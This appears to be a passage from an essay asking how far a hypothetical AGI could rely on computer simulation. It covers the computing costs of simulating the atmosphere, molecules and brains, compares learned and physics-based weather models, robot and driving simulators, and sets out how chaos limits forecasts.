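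Below that width the layers must also become thinner, so each further tenfold refinement takes 10,000 times as much computation. One-metre boxes take about 10²⁵ operations per simulated second. One-millimetre boxes, about the size of the smallest eddies in turbulent air, take 10³⁷. Each cubic millimetre near the ground still contains over 10¹⁶ molecules. Moving all 10⁴⁴ molecules of the atmosphere separately would take 5 × 10⁵⁸ operations per simulated second, assuming a single operation per molecule every two femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds).

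### Molecules

The behavior of a protein or a drug may depend on where single atoms go, so it can't be simulated with averages over a region, as air can. Molecular dynamics programs calculate the forces on every atom, move the atoms slightly and repeat. Most use simple formulas for the forces instead of solving the equations of quantum mechanics. Each step covers about two femtoseconds, so simulating one millisecond takes about 5 × 10¹¹ steps.

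A machine that completed a million steps a second would need nearly six days to simulate that millisecond. Its speed-up factor would be 2 × 10⁻⁹, or 500 million times slower than the real molecule. Many proteins fold within milliseconds, so six days could be an acceptable wait, especially if an AGI simulated many proteins at once. But some drugs stay attached to their targets for hours, and simulating one hour would take the machine about 57,000 years.

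The main obstacle to simulating a protein in real time is that the steps have to happen one after another. The number of operations is a smaller problem. A protein and the water around it might have 100,000 atoms. At 1,000 operations per atom, each step takes 10⁸ operations and each simulated second takes 5 × 10²², only a few times more than the gigawatt data centre could supply in a second. But to keep pace with the real protein, the computer would have to finish each step in two femtoseconds. Light travels only 600 nanometres in that time, and a switch at Sandberg's limit for ordinary matter could change state just twice.

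Calculating a force and moving an atom takes many such changes in sequence. If it takes a thousand, even a computer at the limit would run 500 times slower than the protein. Programs that follow every atom in steps of this size will therefore always be slower than the molecules they simulate. To run faster than the molecules, a program must take much longer steps, treat groups of atoms as single particles, or skip the motion, as neural networks do when they predict a protein's folded shape directly.

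The simple force formulas also fail where chemical bonds break and form, so chemists need quantum mechanics there. An exact calculation is possible only for very small molecules, because electrons affect one another and the program has to consider every possible arrangement of all of them. A water molecule has ten electrons. A modest calculation gives them 24 orbitals, each of which can hold one electron of each spin. With five electrons of each spin, the number of arrangements is C(24, 5)², or about 1.8 billion. Two water molecules together have C(48, 10)² arrangements, about 4 × 10¹⁹, and three have about 10³⁰. Each extra molecule multiplies the work by at least ten billion, so no foreseeable growth in computing power would make this method practical for much larger systems.

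Chemists therefore use approximations. A common one, density functional theory, works mainly with the average density of the electrons, so doubling the size of the molecule multiplies the computation required by roughly eight. It is accurate enough for many materials but unreliable for others, such as some metal compounds whose electrons influence one another strongly.

Quantum computers could remove the exponential growth in memory. A quantum bit, or qubit, can represent one place for one electron, so three water molecules need 144 qubits instead of 10³⁰ stored numbers. The number of operations needed to follow the electrons grows only as a power of the molecule's size, but it still grows in proportion to the simulated time, as the no-fast-forwarding theorem requires for general systems. The qubits must also be almost free of errors, which may take hundreds or thousands of physical qubits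 for each reliable one. Before the simulation starts, the computer has to put the qubits into the molecule's initial state, which can itself be hard.

A quantum computer wouldn't simulate chemistry faster than it happens either. Electrons rearrange in about 10⁻¹⁶ seconds, while each operation on a qubit takes nanoseconds or longer. This doesn't matter for many purposes. For example, a chemist can find out which of two compounds is more stable by comparing their energies, without simulating how either molecule changes over time.

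### Brains and people

Estimates of the computation needed to simulate a human brain differ by a factor of 10³². AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) collects these estimates, largely from a review by the foundation Open Philanthropy.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s for one brain |
|---|---|
| John von Neumann's estimate of 1958 | 10¹¹ |
| Scaling up from the computation that the retina performs | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
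| Number of synapses times the rate at which neurons fire | 10¹² to 10¹⁷ |
| The same, with more complicated neurons | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |
| Proteins, microtubules and dendrites | About 10²¹ |
| Random motion of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

Most of the neuroscientists in an informal poll by Sandberg and Bostrom thought that emulating a human brain would probably take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. AI Impacts found no estimate for a full quantum model, which would take far more computation than the highest figure in the table.

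The brain's energy use is a reason to doubt the highest figure. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which by Landauer's principle is enough to erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at body temperature. A simulation at 10⁴³ FLOP/s would therefore use nearly all its computation on molecular jostling that cannot be part of any bit-erasing computation in the brain. The jostling could still matter if the brain amplified it into different behaviour, as AI Impacts thinks possible. A simulation might then need the molecular detail and still not predict what the person would do.

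A common middle estimate for one human brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about what one high-end AI chip can do. At that rate, simulating eight billion people in real time would take 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, or eight billion such chips. A company with 20 million of them would fall short by a factor of 400. At 150 femtojoules per operation, the arithmetic alone would use 1.2 terawatts, about a third of the world's electricity.

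This result depends heavily on the estimate of computation per brain. At 10¹² FLOP/s per brain, a data centre drawing about 1.2 gigawatts could simulate the whole population. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, even computers running at Landauer's minimum would use about 23 terawatts, somewhat more than humanity's total energy use today. All these figures leave out the rest of the world that people see, touch and respond to.

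A lack of computing power may not be the obstacle, either. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have known the connections between them since 1986. Simulating so few neurons takes very little computation, but AI Impacts reported that, as of 2023, nobody had produced a simulation that behaved like the worm.

### What a computer could afford

Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, which gives a convenient upper limit for computers on the planet. If ordinary computers used all of it at Landauer's minimum, again with a thousand erasures per operation, they would reach about 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP/s. Only reversible computers or computers in space could exceed that for long without overheating the planet.

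The next table compares the computation needed at each level of detail with that ceiling and with the gigawatt data centre's capacity. The figures for the atmosphere and the protein depend on the round numbers above and could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, but most of the gaps between rows are much larger.

| What the computer simulates | Operations per simulated second | Can it keep pace with reality? |
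|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere, 10-kilometre boxes | 10¹¹ | Yes, thousands of times over |
| One brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10¹⁵ | Yes, on about one chip |
| Atmosphere, 100-metre boxes | 10¹⁷ | Yes, in a large data centre |
| All people at 10¹² FLOP/s each | 8 × 10²¹ | Just about, with over a gigawatt |
| Protein in water, every atom | 5 × 10²² | No, because the steps must follow one another |
| All people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each | 8 × 10²⁴ | After about a thousandfold growth |
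| Atmosphere, one-metre boxes | 10²⁵ | After about a thousandfold growth |
| All people at 10²¹ FLOP/s each | 8 × 10³⁰ | Only with a planet's worth of power and near-perfect chips |
| Atmosphere, one-millimetre boxes | 10³⁷ | Not with ordinary computers on Earth |
| All people at 10⁴³ FLOP/s each | 8 × 10⁵² | No |
| Atmosphere, every molecule | At least 5 × 10⁵⁸ | No |
| Earth at Vazza's coarser resolution | 4 × 10⁸² | No |

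Thousandfold growth is plausible, but it requires ten doublings. If chips became twice as efficient every two and a half years, a one-gigawatt data centre would take 25 years to grow that much. Building more data centres would be quicker, though a thousand of them at today's efficiency would use a terawatt.

Sandberg is more optimistic about the long run. He took the historical growth in operations per second per dollar and fitted curves to it that eventually level off. The median curve implied a further improvement of about 20 orders of magnitude, and he put the chance of at least a 100,000-fold improvement at 95 per cent. The lower figure is close to what Landauer's limit still allows. An improvement of 20 orders of magnitude would require reversible computing or almost free energy, because each operation on an ordinary computer would still use electricity, which costs money.

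During a fast takeoff, an AGI would have to rely mostly on existing computers, since power stations and chip factories take years to build, but better programs could arrive within days. Sandberg points out that algorithmic progress has often added 50 to 100 per cent as much as hardware progress, and that its limits are harder to estimate. If an AGI were short of hardware, a program that could describe the same system with less computation could move it several rows up the table at once.

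## How well existing simulators do

Weather and climate models already run faster than the Earth's weather and climate, the largest system that people routinely simulate. *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) describes a run of ICON, a model that covered the globe with boxes 1.25 kilometres wide. It simulated the air, ocean, sea ice, soil and plants, and the carbon that moves among them. On 20,480 processors of JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany, ICON simulated 145.7 days per real day. At that rate, 30 years of climate would take 75 days.

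Extra processors brought diminishing returns. With a tenth as many processors, the speed-up was 32.7, so ten times the hardware made the model only 4.5 times faster. Wider boxes also make it faster, but they leave each processor with too little work to stay busy. With ten-kilometre boxes, adding processors starts to help less once the speed-up reaches about 800. Klocke and colleagues put the practical limit on these chips at about 3,200, with 40-kilometre boxes. On these machines, the model therefore cannot reach the 10,000-fold speed-up that a count of operations suggests for ten-kilometre boxes.

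Narrow boxes matter because many thunderstorms are only a few kilometres wide. A model with 40-kilometre boxes estimates their average effect from a formula, while ICON at 1.25 kilometres can compute the rising air directly. ICON still needs formulas for turbulence and for how raindrops form. Its reported speed comes from runs that covered three simulated hours, or about 74 seconds of computing, which is long enough to time the model but too short to check its simulated climate against observations. Researchers have used wider boxes to simulate decades. The two 30-year runs in *Evaluating local climate in global storm-resolving models with the Köppen-Geiger classification* (2026) used boxes about nine and ten kilometres wide.

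In *SD3*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that their Chinese model SD3 reached 205.7 simulated days per day on 24,576 processors. They present this as surpassing ICON, but SD3 used wider boxes (1.5 kilometres) and a simpler ocean. Klocke and colleagues compare models by assuming that speed is proportional to the cube of the box width. By that rule, SD3 would reach only about 119 days per day at ICON's resolution. The case for SD3's reliability is stronger, because a version with 2.5-kilometre boxes over China and wider ones elsewhere has produced two ten-day forecasts every day since 2021. Those forecasts also draw on AI models, because the large-scale weather patterns in traditional models lose accuracy quickly.

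### Learned weather models

AI models can forecast the weather much faster, and on a single chip. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has used its own model, AIFS, in daily operation since February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) explains that AIFS takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then repeats the process, using its prediction as the current state. Forty rounds make a ten-day forecast, which takes two and a half minutes, so the speed-up factor is 5,760.

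Much of that speed comes from the long steps. At its finest resolution, ICON's atmosphere advances ten seconds per step, so it needs 2,160 steps to cover the same six hours. AIFS also uses wider boxes, about 31 kilometres across. It can take long steps because it has learned from past weather how one state usually leads to another. ECMWF trained it for about three days on a reanalysis of 1979 to 2022, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

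AIFS therefore depends on a slower, physics-based simulator for its training data. It also needs one to prepare each forecast's initial conditions from the latest observations (ECMWF, 2025). The ensemble version, introduced in July 2025, produces 51 forecasts from slightly different starting states. ECMWF reports that it runs over ten times faster than the physics-based ensemble and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

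ECMWF's AI weather model, AIFS, is usually more accurate than its physics-based model. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS's errors are 5 to 15 per cent smaller for most quantities at ranges of up to 15 days. It predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones substantially better but tends to underestimate their strength. An upgrade added forecasts of waves and snow cover, and both beat those of the physics-based model (ECMWF, 2026). For wind speed ten metres above the ground, however, *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found the physics-based ensemble clearly better than the AI ensemble at every range, before any statistical correction.

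A model trained to imitate past weather can also break physical laws. An earlier version of AIFS often forecast negative rainfall, and sometimes forecast more rain from rising warm air than total rain. ECMWF fixed both faults by adding a final layer that restricts the model's outputs to possible values. This improved the rain forecasts, but it didn't make the model conserve energy or mass.

The biggest worry about relying on a simulator is how it handles events more extreme than any in its training data. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that AI models underestimated record-breaking heat more than physics-based models did. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison was unfair. Many AI models are trained to minimise the average squared error, so they forecast the mean of the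 possible outcomes. If the record is 39 degrees and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 34 or 40, such a model will forecast 37 and miss the possible new record. A single run of a physics-based model forecasts one possible outcome, so it sometimes predicts the record.

Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, using temperatures over land in 2022. They counted as a record any temperature above the highest from 1979 to 2017 for that place, month and hour. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for Google's WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to about the same level, although WeatherNext 2 still gave better probabilities of a record. The test covered only heat in a single year, but *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and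 Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports broadly similar results for several kinds of extreme when both types of model have the best available statistical correction. So a learned simulator can be useful somewhat beyond the range of past data, at least in a system as well measured as the atmosphere.

### Why board games are the exception

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess without records of human games, by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours. If a tournament game lasts four hours, people would need 20,000 years to play that many one after another, so AlphaZero played nearly 20 million times faster.

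It could do without them because the simulator contained the real rules. The starting position is known, every move has exactly the effect the rules prescribe, and nobody can dispute who won. Understanding AI points out that a program that wins at chess on a computer has won the real game, whereas a program that drives a simulated car has solved a different and probably easier problem. If the car's simulator has the wrong friction for wet roads, the program will learn to drive with that friction, and even a billion more simulated miles won't correct the error.

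Even if a simulator's rules are perfect, a program trained in it may not practise against everything it might later meet. KataGo is a Go program that became stronger than any human mainly by playing itself. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues published an AI opponent trained to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although amateur players could beat the opponent. It won by steering the game into unusual positions that KataGo had hardly ever met in self-play and misjudged badly. An AGI training in a simulator would also have to find the situations that matter, on top of dealing with any errors in the simulator.

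### Robots

Engineers often train robots in simulation because a real robot is slow, expensive and easy to break. Simulation saves time mainly by running many copies of the robot at once. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues simulated thousands of four-legged robots on one graphics processor. Their control program learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in twenty, and it then worked on a real robot.

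Hands are harder to simulate, because the outcome depends on friction and on small movements where the fingers touch an object. In 2018 OpenAI trained a neural network to turn a block in a robot hand until it matched a requested position. The network got about 100 years of simulated practice in 50 hours, or roughly 17,500 times real time when all the parallel copies of the simulation are added together. OpenAI then counted how many requested positions the network could reach in a row, stopping at 50. The average was about 43 in simulation and 19 on the real hand. Engineers call this loss of performance the sim-to-real gap.

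The gap would have been much wider without domain randomisation. OpenAI didn't know the exact friction, weights and delays of the real hand, so it varied them at random between simulated trials. A network that can handle a wide range of simulated hands has a good chance of handling a real one within that range. When OpenAI trained a network without this variation, the real hand completed only about one request before failing.

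OpenAI used a more elaborate form of the technique to train a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube in 2019, which Understanding AI gives as an example of successful simulation. A conventional program calculated which faces to turn, and a neural network learned to turn them. After about 13,000 years of simulated practice, the hand completed 60 per cent of attempts on moderately scrambled cubes but only 20 per cent on the hardest.

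Domain randomisation is useful to an AGI because it replaces precise knowledge with extra computation. But engineers still have to know which properties to vary and choose ranges that include the true values. It also tends to produce cautious behaviour that works tolerably on every simulated hand, so it is a poor substitute for an accurate simulator when the goal is to predict exactly what one machine will do.

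### Driving

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has combined simulation with real driving. By 2021, its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation, a thousand times as many, according to Understanding AI. Waymo (2026) reports nearly 200 million real miles without a human driver and "billions" of virtual ones.

The real miles also make the simulator realistic, because Waymo can replay a recorded drive and compare the simulated cars and sensors with what the vehicle encountered. Waymo's newest simulator depends less on the company's own recordings. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model already trained on a vast collection of videos, and trained it to produce laser-scanner readings as well as camera images. An engineer can change the weather, move other cars, or ask for a tornado or an elephant on the road. Waymo says one efficient version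 runs in real time, so a single run has a speed-up factor of about 1, and any time saved comes from running many at once. Longer scenes take more computation, and their quality is harder to keep stable.

Waymo calls the results highly realistic but gives no measurement of how closely they match real drives. Nobody could make that comparison for the rarest scenes, such as a taxi meeting an elephant, because hardly any recordings of them exist. Engineers face a similar problem when they ask what would have happened if the taxi had gone ahead instead of giving way. The simulator has to generate the other drivers' reactions, and no recording can show whether those reactions are accurate.

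Waymo's driverless cars have a good safety record. Its researchers compared the 56.7 million miles the cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025 with human driving in the same cities, and estimated that the cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. A company can therefore use simulation to help build a machine that does a dangerous task more safely than people, but the record doesn't show how much simulation contributed, since Waymo also spent years testing on real roads and expanded one city at a time.

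Understanding AI argued that Waymo's remaining weaknesses were in situations that are hard to simulate, such as a police officer directing traffic, since a simulator would need to reproduce the officer's thinking as well as the gestures. It also noted that the driverless service avoided freeways, but Waymo began carrying passengers on them in November 2025. A month later, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars could cross a junction with dead lights, but they sometimes requested confirmation from human staff first. So many cars did this at once that the answers came late and cars blocked the streets, a problem that simulating one car at one dark junction would not have revealed.

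### Learned world models

Genie 3 turns a written description into a scene that a user can explore. It produces 24 images a second and keeps the scene consistent for a few minutes. It is a world model, a learned simulator that predicts how a scene will change when someone acts in it. Understanding AI interprets Isaac King as proposing to train neural networks on data from a simulated physical world, and an accurate world model could supply such data. PYMNTS's *Google World Model AI Accelerates Waymo Robotaxi Expansion* reports that DeepMind opened Project Genie, a prototype based on Genie 3, to subscribers in the United States in January 2026.

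Video models can produce scenes that look right but get the physics wrong. In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video models on simple simulated scenes of moving and colliding shapes, where they could calculate the correct motion exactly. The models predicted almost perfectly when the sizes and speeds lay within the range of their training examples but failed outside it, and making the models larger didn't solve the problem. They seemed to imitate the most similar training example, with colour counting more than speed towards similarity. A model that had learned the law of motion would have ignored colour and handled any speed.

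A 2025 test called Physics-IQ gave video models the first seconds of a filmed experiment with real objects, such as one hitting another, and compared their continuation with the rest of the film. A score of 100 meant that the continuation matched the film as well as a second filming of the same experiment did. The best model at launch scored about 30, and realistic-looking videos did not score higher. A few months later, the developers of a newer model, MAGI-1, reported a score of 56, so these results are a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do. But the test measures agreement over only a few seconds, and an engineer would need much more than that to trust a world model with the design of a machine.

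### Proteins and molecules

In the Singularity Institute's scenario, an AI solved the protein folding problem within hours, and AI has since solved much of it. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 typically predicts a protein's folded shape in minutes because it does so without simulating how the atoms move, which could take days.

The evidence for AlphaFold's accuracy is unusually good. In the 2020 round of a regular competition, entrants had to predict the shapes of proteins from their amino-acid chains. Laboratories had measured these shapes but not yet published them. AlphaFold's typical error along the protein's backbone was about the width of one atom. It had learned from some 170,000 measured structures, which laboratories had been collecting since the 1970s, and from databases of related proteins in other species. So an AI did get past this obstacle by computation, as in the scenario, but it needed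 data from decades of experiments first. A designer of molecular machines would also need to know how a protein moves, how fast it acts and what it would do in a patient, and AlphaFold gives little information about these.

To simulate the motion itself, chemists increasingly use learned force fields, which are neural networks that estimate the forces on atoms. They are trained on quantum-mechanical calculations, usually density functional theory. In 2025 Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released a collection of more than 100 million such calculations, which took about six billion processor-hours. Networks trained on them can give similar answers around 10,000 times faster than density functional theory.

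An AGI could extend this method without a laboratory, because a computer generates the training examples. But the networks reproduce the errors of density functional theory, so they are unreliable for the same metal compounds for which the theory is unreliable. They don't allow longer time steps either, so a simulation with a learned force field still runs far slower than the real molecules move.

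### A whole cell

The most detailed simulation of a living thing from birth to division runs 55 to 82 times slower than real time. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that researchers stripped down to fewer than 500 genes. The simulated cell copies its DNA, makes proteins, grows and divides. The real cycle takes 105 minutes, while each simulated one took four to six days on two graphics processors, according to *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Center for Quantitative Cell Biology, 2026).

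The team's simulation already left out a lot of detail, because it averages the behaviour of individual molecules and does not follow their atoms. Programs that do follow a cell at molecular resolution can cover only short parts of its cycle, as *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* explains. An earlier model of another small bacterium, *Mycoplasma genitalium*, took about ten hours on 128 processor cores to simulate one division, roughly as long as the real cell takes, according to *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype*. For each simulated second, it calculated 28 groups of processes separately and then combined the results. The newer model also gives the molecules realistic positions in space, which takes far more computation.

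Yates (2026) reports in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* that simulated bacterial cells divided, on average, within two minutes of the time real cells take. The model also reproduced the number of ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins, and the lifetimes of its messenger RNAs. But the researchers had repeatedly adjusted the model in response to experiments and used microscope images to constrain its growth, so the match in timing is weaker evidence than a correct forecast for a cell that nobody had measured. *Recent methods from statistical inference and machine learning to improve integrative modeling* (2024) notes that even for this bacterium, biologists don't know the functions and reaction rates of some proteins.

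Zan Luthey-Schulten, who led the work, says that one simulation can give the results of hundreds of experiments at once, because it records every process in the cell. That is an advantage over a microscope, but running many copies helps less with cells than with robots. Simulating 50 cells took the team 15,000 processor-hours, while a small flask can hold many millions of real cells that all divide in under two hours.

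### What good simulators have in common

A simulator's speed says little about how well it matches reality, as these cases show.

| Simulator | Speed-up factor | Match with reality |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's chess | About 20 million, all games together | Exact |
| OpenAI's robot hand, 2018 | About 17,500, all copies together | 43 successes in a row became 19 |
| AIFS, ten-day forecast | 5,760 | Errors mostly 5 to 15 per cent below the physics-based model's |
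| Waymo's learned simulator | About 1 for each run | No published measurement |
| JCVI-syn3A, whole cell | About 1/55 to 1/82 | Division time within two minutes on average |

Outside games, the most accurate simulators are the ones people could correct against many real results. Forecasters can check weather predictions against new measurements every few hours, and AlphaFold had 170,000 known protein structures to learn from. Knowing the physical laws matters less than one might expect. AIFS, a weather model with no equations of motion built in, usually beats a model that has them. Chemists know the laws that govern a cell but still can't calculate its behaviour from them.

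Simulators also work better when their designers already know what can go wrong. Understanding AI gives the example of a rocket whose fuel sloshes in the tank and pushes it off course. Engineers who know about sloshing can include it in the simulator, but they can also design the tank to prevent it. If they have never thought of it, they will do neither, and the simulation won't reveal the problem. An AGI might think of many more possible failures than people do and could simulate each one, but it would still need evidence about which details were safe to omit.

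The middle version of the claim therefore already holds for some tasks. A biologist who needs the shape of an ordinary protein can often skip the measurement, and an engineer can teach a robot to walk with a few real trials instead of thousands. An AGI could probably add more tasks quickly wherever good records exist, since ECMWF needed only three days to train AIFS once it had 44 years of weather data. But the molecular device in the Singularity Institute's scenario would be the first of its kind. Even though simulators for its parts might be excellent, nobody would have any record of how those parts behave together, so the AGI would have little basis for skipping the first real tests.

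## How chaos limits the length of a forecast

In an 1814 essay, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" for the intellect now known as Laplace's demon. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) quotes him as the most famous source of the idea that the world is predictable. Heninger and Johnson write that if he was right, a sufficiently intelligent system should be able to excel at anything.

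Unlike Laplace's demon, which has perfect data, an AGI would have to start from imperfect measurements. For a thrown ball this hardly matters, because a small error in the launch angle causes only a small error in the landing point. But in a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially until the forecast is no better than a guess, even if nothing about the system is random.

### How long a forecast lasts

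The Lyapunov time of a chaotic system is the time in which a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7 (the number e). If the Lyapunov time is τ and the starting error is δ, the error after a time t is δ × e^(t/τ). A forecast is useful until its error reaches the largest size that the user can tolerate, Δ. It therefore lasts for

T = τ × ln(Δ/δ).

Because of the logarithm, every tenfold gain in precision adds the same amount of time to the forecast, about 2.3τ. Improving a measurement from a centimetre to a millimetre extends the forecast as much as going from a millimetre to a tenth of a millimetre, though the second step is usually much harder. Computing speed does not appear in the formula. A faster computer delivers the forecast sooner and can reduce rounding errors, but it can't make up for a poor measurement.

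In a simple pinball example, a ball bounces among three round disks, each with a radius of 2 centimetres and at least 5 centimetres from the others. If the ball hits a disk slightly to one side of the expected point, it meets the surface at a different angle and leaves in a different direction. A sideways error of δ changes the direction by at least 2δ/R, where R is the disk's radius. When the ball reaches the next disk, a distance L away, the error has grown to at least 2Lδ/R, which is 5δ or more here.

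An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, therefore grows to about half a centimetre after 11 bounces and 2.4 centimetres after 12. By then nobody can predict which disk the ball will hit next, or whether it will hit one. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces.

The ball's position could in principle be known more precisely than the width of an atom. For a ball weighing 80 grams, quantum mechanics would allow an error of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would extend the forecast to about 21 bounces. But collisions with air molecules would push the ball off course by more than 10⁻¹⁷ metres, so a forecaster would also need to know the motion of the air.

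The solar system is also chaotic, but on a far longer timescale. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated a Lyapunov time of about five million years for the inner planets. By the formula, an error of 15 metres in Earth's position would take about 115 million years to grow to 150 million kilometres, the distance from Earth to the Sun. Over one million years, the error would grow by only about a fifth.

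Errors grow more slowly in weather forecasts than in predictions of pinball, but faster than in predictions of planetary orbits. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) puts the doubling time of errors in current weather forecasts at about a day, which corresponds to a Lyapunov time of about 1.4 days.

| System | Lyapunov time | Extra forecast from ten times better measurements |
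|---|---|---|
| Pinball among three disks | 0.6 bounces | 1.4 bounces |
| Weather, at today's level of error | 1.4 days | 3.3 days |
| Earth's mantle, if it is chaotic | Probably at least 100,000 years | At least 230,000 years |
| Inner planets | About 5 million years | About 11.5 million years |

The figure for the mantle, the slowly moving rock that drives earthquakes and volcanoes, comes from AI Impacts. Chaos in the mantle doesn't prevent forecasts over a human lifetime. Earthquakes are still hard to predict because nobody can easily measure what is happening inside a fault, and rock breaks much faster than the mantle moves.

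### Why the weather may have a fixed limit

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that weather forecasts may have a maximum length, however precise the measurements, because small air movements change faster than large ones. An error in a gust soon spoils the forecast of the gusts around it, then spreads to a cloud, a storm and eventually the weather of a continent. The formula, in contrast, allows a forecast of any length if the measurement is precise enough.

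Suppose an error takes five days to spread from weather systems of half the largest size to the very largest. In the kind of turbulence that produces a fixed limit, each halving of the size shortens this time by about 37 per cent. The previous doubling therefore took 3.1 days, the one before that took 2 days, and so on down to the smallest eddies. Even an endless series of such steps adds up to only

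5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

Suppose that forecasters could measure everything perfectly down to about a thousandth of the largest size, which is ten halvings. All the remaining steps together would take about three hours, so better instruments could extend the forecast by no more than that. Meteorologists often reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this fixed limit, not the ordinary growth of errors in any chaotic system.

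The argument depends on how the wind's energy is divided between large and small eddies. If all eddies changed at the same rate, every step would take equally long and the sum of the series would have no limit. Selz and Craig note that, in wind measurements, this division changes at around 400 kilometres. Above that size, the energy falls so steeply as eddies get smaller that the steps take about equally long, but below it the steps get shorter, as the argument requires.

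Detailed physics-based models support Lorenz's conclusion. In these models, tiny errors grow first in rain clouds and thunderstorms. Within 6 to 12 hours, the clouds no longer match in two simulations that started out nearly identical. The differences then spread outwards, partly through waves in the air, and reach the largest weather patterns after about two weeks.

Estimates of the limit vary. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites a calculation that cutting today's errors in a forecast's starting conditions tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In other simulations, errors stopped growing after 17 days at those latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics.

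Nobody can measure the limit directly. As Selz and Craig (2023) point out in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, that would require a second Earth, identical except for one small change, to see how far its weather departed from the original's. Researchers have to compare simulations instead, so their result is only as good as the model they use.

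### What learned weather models add

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, a learned weather model from Google DeepMind. They started each forecast from a reconstruction of the weather on a given date and compared the result with the weather that followed. They then calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, adjusted those numbers slightly and tried again, hundreds of times.

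Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting states of forecasts to fit the weather that followed. For 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the average error at ten days by 86 per cent. For 61 of those times, they fitted the starting state to 32 days of later weather. The resulting forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33.

But nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because the method uses the weather being forecast to find the starting state. Vonich and Hakim say that finding such starting states in real time remains an open problem. They also fitted forecasts to only the first 14 days of weather, and these kept some advantage until about day 30. But the fit had kept these forecasts close to the real weather until day 14, and after that their errors grew about as fast as they do early in an ordinary forecast.

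The adjustments may have corrected faults in GraphCast as well as errors in the data. To check this, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to another learned model, Pangu-Weather. The adjusted states reduced GraphCast's error at four days by 62 per cent, but Pangu-Weather's by only 21 per cent. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which explains some of the difference, but Vonich and Hakim conclude that some of the adjustments were specific to GraphCast. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) adds that nobody has yet repeated the optimisation with another model.

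Selz and Craig found a different problem, which is that small errors grow too slowly in Pangu-Weather. In 2023 they ran it from five nearly identical starting states, which differed by a thousandth of today's uncertainty about the real state. They did the same with ICON, a physics-based model, using boxes 2.5 kilometres wide. After three days, the differences between the runs, measured by the variance of the wind, were about 100,000 times larger in ICON than in Pangu-Weather. If errors really grew as slowly as they do in Pangu-Weather, better measurements could extend forecasts without limit.

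In a 2026 study, Selz and Craig tested six learned weather models, including GraphCast, and none reproduced the butterfly effect realistically. In some models small errors did grow quickly at first, but this growth came from numerical noise instead of storms. In two models it disappeared when the researchers used ordinary processors instead of graphics chips.

This weakens Vonich and Hakim's challenge, because if GraphCast underestimates the harm that small errors do, its month-long forecasts are weak evidence that the real atmosphere is predictable that far ahead. Vonich and Hakim reply that they compared their forecasts with real weather. They argue that no starting state should have led to a good month-long forecast if small errors always ruined the large-scale pattern within two weeks. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect the largest patterns only weakly.

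That is possible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The researchers already knew the later weather and could adjust millions of numbers in the starting state to match it, so they may have introduced errors that happened to cancel the effects of storms GraphCast can't represent. The result shows that GraphCast can follow the real weather for a month from a specially chosen start, but not that any measurement could identify that start beforehand.

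In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why learned models are accurate but lack the butterfly effect. The training data leave out small, fast movements, so a model learns their average effect on the large ones but not how quickly they amplify errors. They tested this on a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, had about a seventh of the forecast error of networks trained on the complete data. But only networks trained on complete or nearly complete data showed rapid error growth like the butterfly effect.

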